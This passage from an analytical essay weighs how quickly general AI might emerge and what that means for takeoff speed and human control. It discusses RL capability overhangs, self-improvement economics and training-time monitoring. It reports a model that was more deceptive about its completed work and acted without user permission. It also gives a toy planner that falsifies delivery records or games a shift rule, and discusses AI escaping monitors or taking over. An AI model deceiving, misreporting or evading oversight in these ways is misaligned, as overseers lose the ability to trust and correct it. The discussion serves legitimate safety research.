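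METR's time horizons measure something closer to agency. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, so the longest time horizon doubled at least eight times in three years.

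Progress on this measure has been very fast but fairly regular. The horizon grew by a factor of about 3.5 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and by a similar factor between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's January table implies a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. This acceleration fits a release of unused skill, but no model in these figures scores far above the models released around it. METR tests finished models rather than every step of a training run, but a sudden jump during a run should still appear as a large gap between releases.

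The more recent readings are much less informative. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound. In March 2026, METR also corrected its values for recent models down by up to 20%, and it describes its June figures as not robust. This measure could therefore have missed a large jump in the middle of 2026, though the Capabilities Index, which runs to September, doesn't show one.

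### Whether the training released old skill or added new skill

The trends can't show where the gains came from. If reasoning training mostly releases skill a model already has, the models did have an overhang, and its size matters. If the training mostly adds new skill, we can learn much less about an overhang from the gains.

Researchers study this by comparing a *base model*, which has only been through the initial training on text, with the same model after *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and receives a reward for correct ones. The main measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

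pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 60% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 42% of the problems on average, and the base model solves 5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model can solve at most seven.

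Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models working on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. A base model could get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read its working on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained a valid solution.

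Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, but that the model's abilities remain bounded by those of the base model. They found that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can add new patterns of reasoning. They don't think the limit applies to reinforcement learning in general, and they suggest training at larger scale and letting models interact with an environment over many turns.

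Part of the explanation is that the training can reward only what the model produces. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the training draws 16 attempts, there is about an 85% chance that none is correct and the model learns nothing useful from that round. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that most of the losses occur on problems like this, which the base model rarely solves. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that once the model's strategies have become specialised, any update that raises its success with one attempt must lower its success on some problem.

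*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training stalls on problems the model never solves, but argues that a curriculum can help the model exceed the base model's limits. The paper also proposes a reasonable test: whether a trained model solves problems that its base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts. By that test, the limit Yue and colleagues observed may come from the training method rather than the models.

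Two further studies tried to reproduce the effect of the training without changing the base model's weights. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences written by reasoning models into categories, such as checking a result or going back to revise an approach. For each category, they found a direction that, when added to the base model's internal activity, made it behave that way. They then had the base model write the solution while the reasoning model determined which direction to add and when.

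In a 2026 revision of the study, this combination closed about 76% of the gap between base models and four models trained by reinforcement learning, though it altered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model scored 61% alone and 82% with the combination, while the trained model scored 96%. Random directions made the results worse than no intervention. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. For distilled models, the combination closed at most about a third of the gap and sometimes made the base model worse, which fits the claim that distillation teaches new mechanisms.

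The exact percentages may not be reliable. The first version of the study reported that the combination closed 82% of the gap for one distilled model on a school mathematics test, but the revision reports 32% for the same pair of models on the same test. The mathematics tests also leave out most of what an agent has to do. A base model that needs another model to signal when to check its work is also missing something important, because in a person we would probably regard knowing when to check as part of reasoning.

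Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, instead transferred individual tokens from a trained model to its base model. They tested a base model with 4 billion weights on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score, with one attempt per problem, from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the gain from reinforcement learning. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced about a third of the gain with no other tokens inserted.

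A borrowed token can change all the text that follows, so 4% of the tokens may have far more than 4% of the influence. With the borrowed tokens, the base model's answers became nearly twice as long. Using the base model's own preferred token at the same positions gave a score of only 14.7%, so the trained model had learned to choose better tokens there.

### What these studies imply for an overhang

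In these small models, control develops quickly. Zhang and colleagues selected the version of their model from training step 460, so a few hundred steps were enough to nearly double its score. Training changed a small number of influential decisions, roughly as one would expect if it had given more control to reasoning the network could already do. The middle row of the toy model also gives about 460 steps, but this is a coincidence.

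The stored skill was much less impressive. A fast shift of control raised this model's success rate from one competition problem in ten to one in five. The trained model still had more skill to release, because it solved 61.4% of the problems when it had 256 attempts at each. Some of those successes would be lucky guesses, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. But if the model could reliably recognise its own good attempts, its score with a single answer might double or triple. Even after that large gain, it would fail to solve some problems that talented teenagers solve.

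Competition mathematics is only one stored skill, and a large model might gain more from combining knowledge of many subjects than from any single one. The leading models are also much bigger than the ones studied, and their developers publish few details about their training. So the studies show that an overhang can exist and that training can release part of it quickly, but they give no reason to think that a base model contains abilities far beyond human level.

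### Released over years, or still to come

On one reading of this record, the overhang was real and developers have been releasing it gradually since 2024. Reasoning training released some of it, and tools and better memory management released more. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness and the same weights, which looks like an overhang of this kind. On this reading, the weak beginning has already lasted for years. Base models could do some general reasoning, but only rarely and unreliably, and each round of training gave that reasoning more influence.

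On the other reading, none of this was the event Ruthenis had in mind, because the general component still hasn't formed. He defends a version of this in a later post, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. He expected that language models could grow a thousand times larger without developing agency, as long as the training setup stayed the same. He also expected that someone would eventually remove this limitation with a design change that looked minor, and that a general component would form in the next large training run. If he is right, progress until then only adds to the stored skill available to the component when it forms.

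*Foom & Doom 2* makes a similar distinction. It argues that a language model produces a particular output almost always because people would produce it in similar circumstances, whereas a brain-like AI would produce it to serve an explicit plan, which ultimately came from the AI's past rewards. If most of what current models do is still imitation, their steady progress is weak evidence of how an AI of the other kind would develop. But reinforcement learning now shapes a growing part of what language models do, so the contrast is less clear than it was when developers trained them mainly to predict text.

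Ruthenis's position has also weakened somewhat. A commenter on the later post suggested that language models might become powerful agents by planning in writing, even if they could do little planning internally. Ruthenis replied that making them into general agents this way would probably take so much computation that a new design would arrive first. He called this a hunch, based partly on the repeated failures of early agents. The hunch is much less plausible now that models finish tasks of 12 hours or more by writing out their reasoning, though he could answer that such tasks don't require general intelligence.

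The main weakness of the second reading is that its defenders can always give that answer. The reading fits steady progress at any speed, because any ability that arrives gradually can count as pre-general. The first reading has a similar problem, since its defenders could describe almost any improvement as the release of something already there. Telling the two readings apart would require each side to make a prediction before the next major change in training, such as one that lets a model keep learning while it works.

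Researchers could first measure the old model's stored skill by giving it thousands of attempts at unfamiliar problems in many unrelated subjects, then test copies of the new model saved throughout its training run on the same problems. If developers release the overhang bit by bit, the new model should mostly become reliable at problems the old one sometimes solved, with different subjects improving at different times. If a general component forms and takes over, the new model should, within a short stretch of the run, begin to solve problems the old one never solved in many subjects at once. Inspecting the network should also show that the same mechanism has started to determine its decisions in all those subjects.

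A single gradual result wouldn't refute Ruthenis, who could say that this was the wrong change. Expecting a jump would be much harder to defend if developers eventually built systems that had every ability on nostalgebraist's list, learned unfamiliar subjects and pursued goals for months, and if their abilities never rose abruptly during a training run.

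## What each beginning implies for the speed of AI takeoff

The resources a general component has when it forms are a poor guide to how quickly those resources will grow, and fast growth soon makes up for starting with few. A strong start therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a fast takeoff, or a weak start to a slow one.

Suppose a weak component has 1/k of the resources a strong one would have had, and its resources double every T. It reaches the strong component's starting level after

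t = T × log₂(k)

If k is 1,000, this takes about ten doublings, which is ten days if T is one day and 40 months if T is four months. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured k or T. As in the toy model of control during training, the starting point matters much less than the rate of growth. Slowing growth from one doubling a day to one every four months makes the wait about 120 times longer.

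A strong component would also improve in the meantime. If it too doubled every T, the weak one would always reach each level ten doublings later than the strong one. A weak start would then delay takeoff without changing how long it lasts. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models the initial speed-up from handing AI research over to AI, and similarly treats the returns to further research and the limits of software as separate questions.

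While the component is weak, it grows mainly because training gives it a larger share of the existing network. Once it has most of the network, further growth has to come from better software and more hardware. The speed of takeoff therefore depends largely on how fast AI research goes, including research done by AI.

### When AI does the research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computation it takes to train a system with a given ability. If A doubles, the same ability takes half the computation. In the model,

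growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, λ describes how much progress speeds up as R increases, and β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI does the research, R rises with A, because better software means more or better researchers. In the simplest case, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ/β is above 1, slows down if it is below 1, and keeps A doubling at a constant pace if it is exactly 1.

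Small differences in the ratio have large effects. The next table assumes that β is 1 and that A takes four months to double at first. Ten doublings raise A about a thousandfold.

| λ/β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 81 months |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | Just over 1 month | 23 months |

At 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 31 months in the model. Economists call such a point a singularity, though real software would reach some limit before then.

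Whether general intelligence starts strong or weak can change R, and so the date when the feedback begins, but not λ or β, which are properties of the research. After a strong start, a company might have useful artificial researchers almost immediately. After a weak start, it would have to wait for them, unless the heuristics around the general component could already do much of the research. In that case, the feedback could begin before general intelligence had formed.

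### Estimates of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β from past growth rates. When software improves at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that A and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, the dividing line. Both figures are uncertain. They also cite estimates that A, measured across the whole process of developing a model, grows as much as tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the ratio would be about 2.1.

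Even a ratio above 1 wouldn't guarantee that progress sustains its own acceleration, because research effort may not rise in proportion to A. For effort to rise, better software has to make AI more capable, and more capable AI has to speed up research. Their figures imply that each doubling of A adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's Capabilities Index. They calculate that progress could sustain its own acceleration, without more people or hardware, if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, so it keeps pace with A.

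Their rough estimate of the real figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains. Technical workers in a wider METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point.

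These are averages over more than a year, and the effect is probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The same month, two of the study's researchers called their calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

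Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which compared Claude with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic also reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It is hard to work out from these figures how much faster research goes, because people still do the rest of the work. If AI instantly finished tasks that had taken a quarter of the researchers' time, research would still take 75% as long as before, which is only about a third faster.

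AI may also help with some parts of research far more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation. If AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient and nobody improves the other, the total falls to just over half, so A has not quite doubled. Progress would speed up briefly and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, but improves much more slowly at other economically valuable work. A pre-general system could drive this, but it would not amount to takeoff until the new ability spread to other subjects, possibly through a general component.

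*Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction of this sort will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It expects models to become central to AI development, but it also expects more agents and computation to bring more waste and repetition. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows for faster growth because it adds an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other research sectors lead to a singularity within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

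### Whether computing power would hold research back

Researchers need computers to run experiments on, and a million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a turn. Epoch has raised this as an objection to the idea that software could accelerate without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection with a standard formula from economics:

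Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and α sets the relative weight of K and L. ρ measures how well K and L can replace each other. If ρ is negative and K is fixed, the pace has a ceiling no matter how much L grows. With K at 1 and α at one half, that ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times the present pace.

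| ρ | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | About 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |

Epoch used −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing, and concluded that a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. It acknowledged that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

Forethought doubts that studies of factories are a useful guide. In these studies, the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Finally, better software lets each experiment use less compute, so when A doubles, the same machines can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability.

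A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are useful. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world can now run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago. Yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed as a result. This is a good reply, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in software helped mainly with very large training runs. If that continues, AI researchers might invent methods that bring little benefit until somebody builds a bigger computer.

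Forethought estimates that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case computing power would limit progress only in the later stages. It tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, advance AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation would.

Data might eventually settle the value of ρ, but they haven't yet. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and computing power replace each other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports wide disagreement among experts about whether anything would block the feedback. AI companies could test this by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham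 and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

### How many copies the hardware can run

Computing power also determines how many general systems can work at once. Suppose a company trains its first general system with 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over 100 days, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. When training ends, the same machines can run about 58,000 copies of the system if each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 580 if each needs 10¹⁷.

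The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that costly inference, the computation needed to run a trained model, would make early general systems scarce. A company might first reach general ability by letting a system reason for a very long time about each problem. If that took a hundred times as much computation per copy, the company would have hundreds of artificial workers instead of the tens of thousands it might have expected. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the effective workforces of the leading AI companies will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. The machines in this example could run even 100,000 copies only if each used less than 6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

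The copies would also need the same computers as their experiments, so a company that used all its computers to run artificial researchers would have none left for experiments. Epoch estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

A strong start could make the scarcity worse. A component with "terabytes of working memory" that runs for every decision would presumably cost more to operate than one that runs a few times a day. The company might therefore have 580 copies after a strong start and 58,000 after a weak one. If the weak component handled 1% of the decisions in each copy, the company would get the same total amount of general reasoning either way. The results would probably differ, because 580 systems that can follow a long chain of thought may solve problems that 58,000 systems that reason only briefly can't.

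The scarcity would be temporary. If the cost of running a copy fell by two-thirds each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use for training, the company could go from 580 copies to 58,000 in a little over four years. If its hardware also grew about 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity has been growing, it would need only about two years. Costly inference would therefore slow the early part of takeoff more than the rest.

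### Continuous progress or a chain reaction

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an influential case for continuous progress. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that brings almost as much growth and military power. He concluded that AI would transform the world before anyone built the most powerful systems.

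Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. He called this scenario a slow takeoff, but he meant a few years of very rapid change in which people could still easily make mistakes.

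The human lineage looks like a counterexample to gradual growth, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost no technology. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select either species for usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when it isn't being selected for. Engineers do try to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to rise more steadily.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a fast takeoff, answered Christiano in 2021 with the example of the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. An hour before the reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it contained nearly all the same technology but produced no useful power. So a slightly worse version may always exist, as Christiano says, and still have almost none of the effects. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the machinery of a human brain but can't travel even part of the way to the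 Moon.

Yudkowsky also doubted that economic output would give a warning. He pointed out that scientists can design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining delay comes from institutions. Better AI would not shorten that delay unless it could get round the institutions. He therefore expected growth to stay near its usual rate until a very powerful AI ended it abruptly.

Christiano compares the usefulness of successive systems, while Yudkowsky asks how a system's usefulness depends on its ingredients. If general intelligence started powerful, it would be a clear case of what Yudkowsky describes, since a small change in a planner would suddenly let it apply all its resources to every subject. But the effect on the world would depend on how much better the new system was than the best existing one. If existing systems could already do nearly everything it could, even an abrupt change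 inside the network might look like a normal new release.

Recent evidence doesn't clearly favour Christiano or Yudkowsky. The fairly regular rise in METR's time horizons fits Christiano's view of AI progress. The economic effects have been small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Such small effects are roughly what Yudkowsky would expect, but Christiano's prediction concerns a later stage, and output could still double over four years before it doubles in one.

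### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a much sharper takeoff, even without AI speeding up its own research. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superhuman in general, but that another, more brain-like kind of AI will. He thinks it will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive AI of this kind to one that outperforms people in almost every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which allows millions of person-years for the same step.

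Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm. The brain's whole design fits into a fairly small genome. With that same design, people invented farming, science and spacecraft, and a person can learn to control a new kind of robot with a few hours of practice. Byrnes expects the new AI to pick up new tasks in the same way, so companies wouldn't need long development to adapt it to each industry.

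He also expects it to need very little hardware. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a system with human-level ability at human speed. If such a card performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the machines in the earlier example could run about 580,000 copies, so Ord's scarcity would never arise. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could also train their own.

An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found anything so valuable. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he gives a few examples of ideas that came later than they could have, such as wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a large prize, though its proof might be short. These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden, but not that this one exists. The brain is better evidence that it does, but a design with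 a short description can still take a very long search to find. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years excludes that search because it counts only the work done after the new approach has begun to work.

The brain also needs years of experience and a lot of culture before it can do science. If culture explains most of human achievement, as one of Ruthenis's critics argued, copying the brain's algorithm would be only part of the task. An AI could read what people have written much faster than a child can learn it, so the rest might not take long.

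Another objection is that language models might become superhuman first, or might discover the new kind of AI themselves. Byrnes rejects the first possibility but doesn't argue for his view there. He thinks language models will help with the discovery as other research tools do, and he is more concerned with what happens afterwards. The order matters for takeoff, though, because if highly capable language models are already in use everywhere, the new AI would have less of a lead over everything else, and people would have stronger tools for dealing with it. The new technology would still jump from unimpressive to superhuman, as he describes, but the jump might affect the world less.

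### The time that experiments take

Research outside computers has a delay that neither better software nor more copies can entirely remove. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence helps a researcher choose what to test but doesn't make a test finish sooner. In Luuk's model, a fraction r of the available ideas would lead to progress. A researcher finds the best idea with probability q, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance of picking a productive idea is therefore

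q + (1 − q) × r

If half of all ideas are productive, a superhuman system with a q of 0.9 makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary researcher with a q of 0.1. If one idea in ten is productive, it is about 4.8 times as fast. As productive ideas become rarer still, the advantage approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two values of q.

Luuk tested this with a simulated search through 100 possible improvements, some of which depend on earlier ones. The superhuman system's advantage over the ordinary researcher stayed between 1.8-fold and 8.9-fold. Even a system that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. Luuk concludes that a system could be superintelligent from the moment it forms and still need months or years to make major advances in physical technology.

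The limit of 9 comes from the chosen values of q. Nobody knows what value describes a human scientist, and if it were 0.001, a system at 0.9 could be up to 900 times as fast. The model also rules out several ways intelligence could save time, such as designing a quicker test, running many tests at once, or finding the answer in already published results. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves out discovery by reasoning alone and isn't an empirical model of real AI systems.

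Luuk also accepts that progress can be much faster where tests happen inside computers, as they mostly do in AI research. AI experiments still take time on scarce machines, so the argument partly depends on the dispute over computing power. Luuk's argument is stronger against the idea that a powerful AI would quickly invent new medicines or factories. An AI that started powerful could become far better than people at software and mathematics and still have to wait for laboratory results, just as people do.

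### Where current forecasts fall

Few forecasters discuss whether general intelligence will start strong or weak, so placing them in the next table requires some inference. Byrnes's new AI belongs in the first row because a single general algorithm would control the whole system from the beginning, with no older heuristics to overrule it. Ruthenis belongs there too if his footnote is right, but most of his argument assumes a weak start, which unused skill ends within a few training steps. Christiano expects many gradual improvements, which is closer to a weak start.

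The columns separate takeoffs by how long they last, with the dividing line at roughly a year. Luuk counts anything longer than a few weeks as slow, while other people call a takeoff of several years fast. The third row covers forecasts that leave the starting point open. It includes a small METR study from August 2025, in which experts gave a 20% chance, and experienced forecasters an 8% chance, that growth in effective computing power (hardware and software progress combined) would become three times as fast by 2029.

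| | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Strong start | *Foom & Doom 1*: superhuman AI after 0 to 30 more person-years of research | Luuk: physical experiments take months or years, even for a superintelligent system |
| Weak start | Ruthenis: the general component becomes powerful within a few training steps | Christiano: several years of large, visible effects; *Lossy self-improvement*: close to linear progress |
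| Start not specified | Forethought: 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software within a year | METR study: 80% (experts) and 92% (forecasters) against a threefold acceleration by 2029 |

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast doesn't imply either a fast or a slow takeoff. An AI could do all the research that people do now and still make slower and slower progress, if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the AI's ability to find them.

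Most published forecasts give a date for AGI but don't cover what happens next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, finds that these dates have moved earlier across several forecasting methods. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends now point to the 2030s. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers that the report cites, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to reconcile with a fast takeoff, although part of it reflects the time businesses would need to adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the wording of a question alone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

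## What each beginning implies for human control

A slow takeoff gives people time, but they keep control of an AI system only if they can notice a problem, limit the damage and correct the cause. With a strong start, they may have little chance to do any of this once the general component exists, so they have to do most of the work before training or deployment. With a weak start, there is a period when the component exists but can't yet do great harm. People could learn from experiments on it during that period if they recognised it and studied the right part of it.

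### Preparing for a strong start

If general intelligence grows out of a planner that already runs a system, engineers can at least study the planner while it is still narrow. The planner determines most of what the system does, so they have good reason to find out what sets its targets. They could also reduce its authority then. In a program like AlphaGo Zero, they would only have to change the code. In a network that has learned to rely on its planner, they would have to retrain the network, and later training might restore the planner's authority because the system performs better that way.

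What people learned about the narrow planner might not hold for the general one. Suppose the delivery firm's planner aims to have no undelivered parcels at six o'clock. While it can only plan routes on a street map, the only way to achieve this is to deliver the parcels. Once it understands people and paperwork, it could also persuade customers to cancel their orders, or record parcels as delivered while they are still in the van. Its target would be the same, and years of safe operation would not have revealed the problem.

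Some commenters on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* think the preparation could be fairly short. They favour value learning, in which an AI's goal is to find out what people value and act on it. The AI would need only a rough idea of human values at first, as long as it didn't kill everyone while it learned the details. One commenter estimates that the goal would fit into a short paragraph, perhaps with an equation. But value learning works only for a system that is already general, as one of its supporters acknowledges, so nobody could test it properly on a narrow planner. Describing the goal well also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a planner that pursues it.

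### What a weak system can teach

Ruthenis accepts that a weak start could leave a brief period in which people have a general AI that can't easily overpower them, but he doubts that they would use it well. Heuristics would still produce nearly everything the system does, so an alignment technique that works on the heuristics would look successful even if it left the general component untouched. A technique aimed at the general component would look ineffective because it would change so little of the system's behavior. Engineers who judged by results would keep the first technique and drop the second, and would discover their mistake only when the general component took over.

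Suppose engineers train the delivery system to cancel any route that keeps a driver on the road for more than ten hours. The rule passes every test because the heuristics that propose routes count hours in the usual way. Later, a dominant general component invents a way to split a driver's shift between two subsidiaries, with seven hours at each. The driver works fourteen hours, but the rule never applies because no single route exceeds ten.

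Ruthenis expects tools for looking inside networks to fail in a similar way. A tool built for a pre-general system might recognise the circuits it uses to deceive people, but a general component could assemble new ones, so removing the known circuits wouldn't help for long. He also doubts that pre-general AI systems could supervise a general one, because they couldn't keep up with its new ways of thinking.

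*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that lessons from current models are relevant to more powerful ones, and that safety methods with no sign of success today are unlikely to work on future systems. A developer who took this view would discard the techniques that Ruthenis thinks are necessary. That would be sensible if the parts of the system that control its behaviour now will still control it later, but dangerous otherwise.

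The critic who expects no jump at the threshold also thinks the problems don't change much in kind there, so engineers can start learning about them beforehand. If current models are already general, as cfoster0 considered possible, engineers have been experimenting on weak general systems for years and have had plenty of time to learn, though they may have spent it studying the wrong part.

Alignment can get worse even between closely related models. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview about the model with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. This counts against the hope that a more capable model will be easier to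 align because it better understands what people want. But OpenAI found the problem in internal tests, and nothing suggests that a new component caused it.

### Catching the component during training

Ruthenis argues that outward behaviour shows whether a system is general only in extreme cases, such as when it can produce only gibberish or has already outwitted its guards and taken over the world. One commenter expects a warning somewhere between these extremes, because a newly general mind would still have to build the mental tools it needs, much as a programmer with a very basic language has to write everything from scratch. This is less reassuring if the overhang is large, because the network would already contain most of those tools.

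Ruthenis therefore suggests looking inside the network with a tool that recognises the core of general intelligence. Engineers would run it throughout training, and as soon as it detected the core forming, they would stop training and experiment on the still-weak system. He concedes that nobody has such a tool. If the core grew quickly, the engineers would also have to interrupt training very often, which could make it much slower and more expensive. Even then, the system might be extremely dangerous, and he compares it to a human genius running on a computer.

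The toy model of how control shifts during training gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the tool can detect the component once it makes 1% of decisions, and the engineers want to stop before it makes 10%. Its odds grow 11-fold between those points, so the engineers need to inspect the network at least once every

ln 11 / ln g

steps, where g is the factor by which each step multiplies the odds. The next table assumes that a step takes one minute and that an inspection interrupts training for ten minutes. As before, the numbers are invented.

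| Growth in the odds per step | Longest safe gap between inspections | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 6 minutes | About 170% |
| 1% | About 4 hours | About 4% |
| 0.01% | About 17 days | Less than 0.1% |

Engineers could avoid most of the interruptions by saving copies of the network during training and inspecting them on other machines. If they found the component late, they could return to an earlier copy. This is safe only if they have isolated the network well enough that it can't do harm while it trains.

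The missing tool is a bigger obstacle. Researchers could track the hidden method in the clock-arithmetic network because they had already worked out what it was, but nobody knows what a general component would look like. The J-space method partly answers Ruthenis's worry about tools that recognise only known circuits, since it shows which concepts are active without needing a list of suspicious ones in advance. However, the method requires each concept to correspond to a single token, and a concept that a system has just invented is unlikely to do so.

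Companies' existing monitoring targets particular kinds of misconduct. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on its models' internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which look for things like unauthorised access and data theft. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A response time of an hour would be short enough for the second and third rows of the table, but not for the first. A weak general component would probably not trigger an alert if it did none of the things the monitoring is designed to detect.

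If general intelligence started out powerful, a tool could detect the component responsible only after it was already in charge. Engineers would do better to monitor the planner's world-model and stop training when the model began to cover subjects outside the planner's usual domain. They would at least know where to look, whereas a component that started weak could form almost anywhere in the network.

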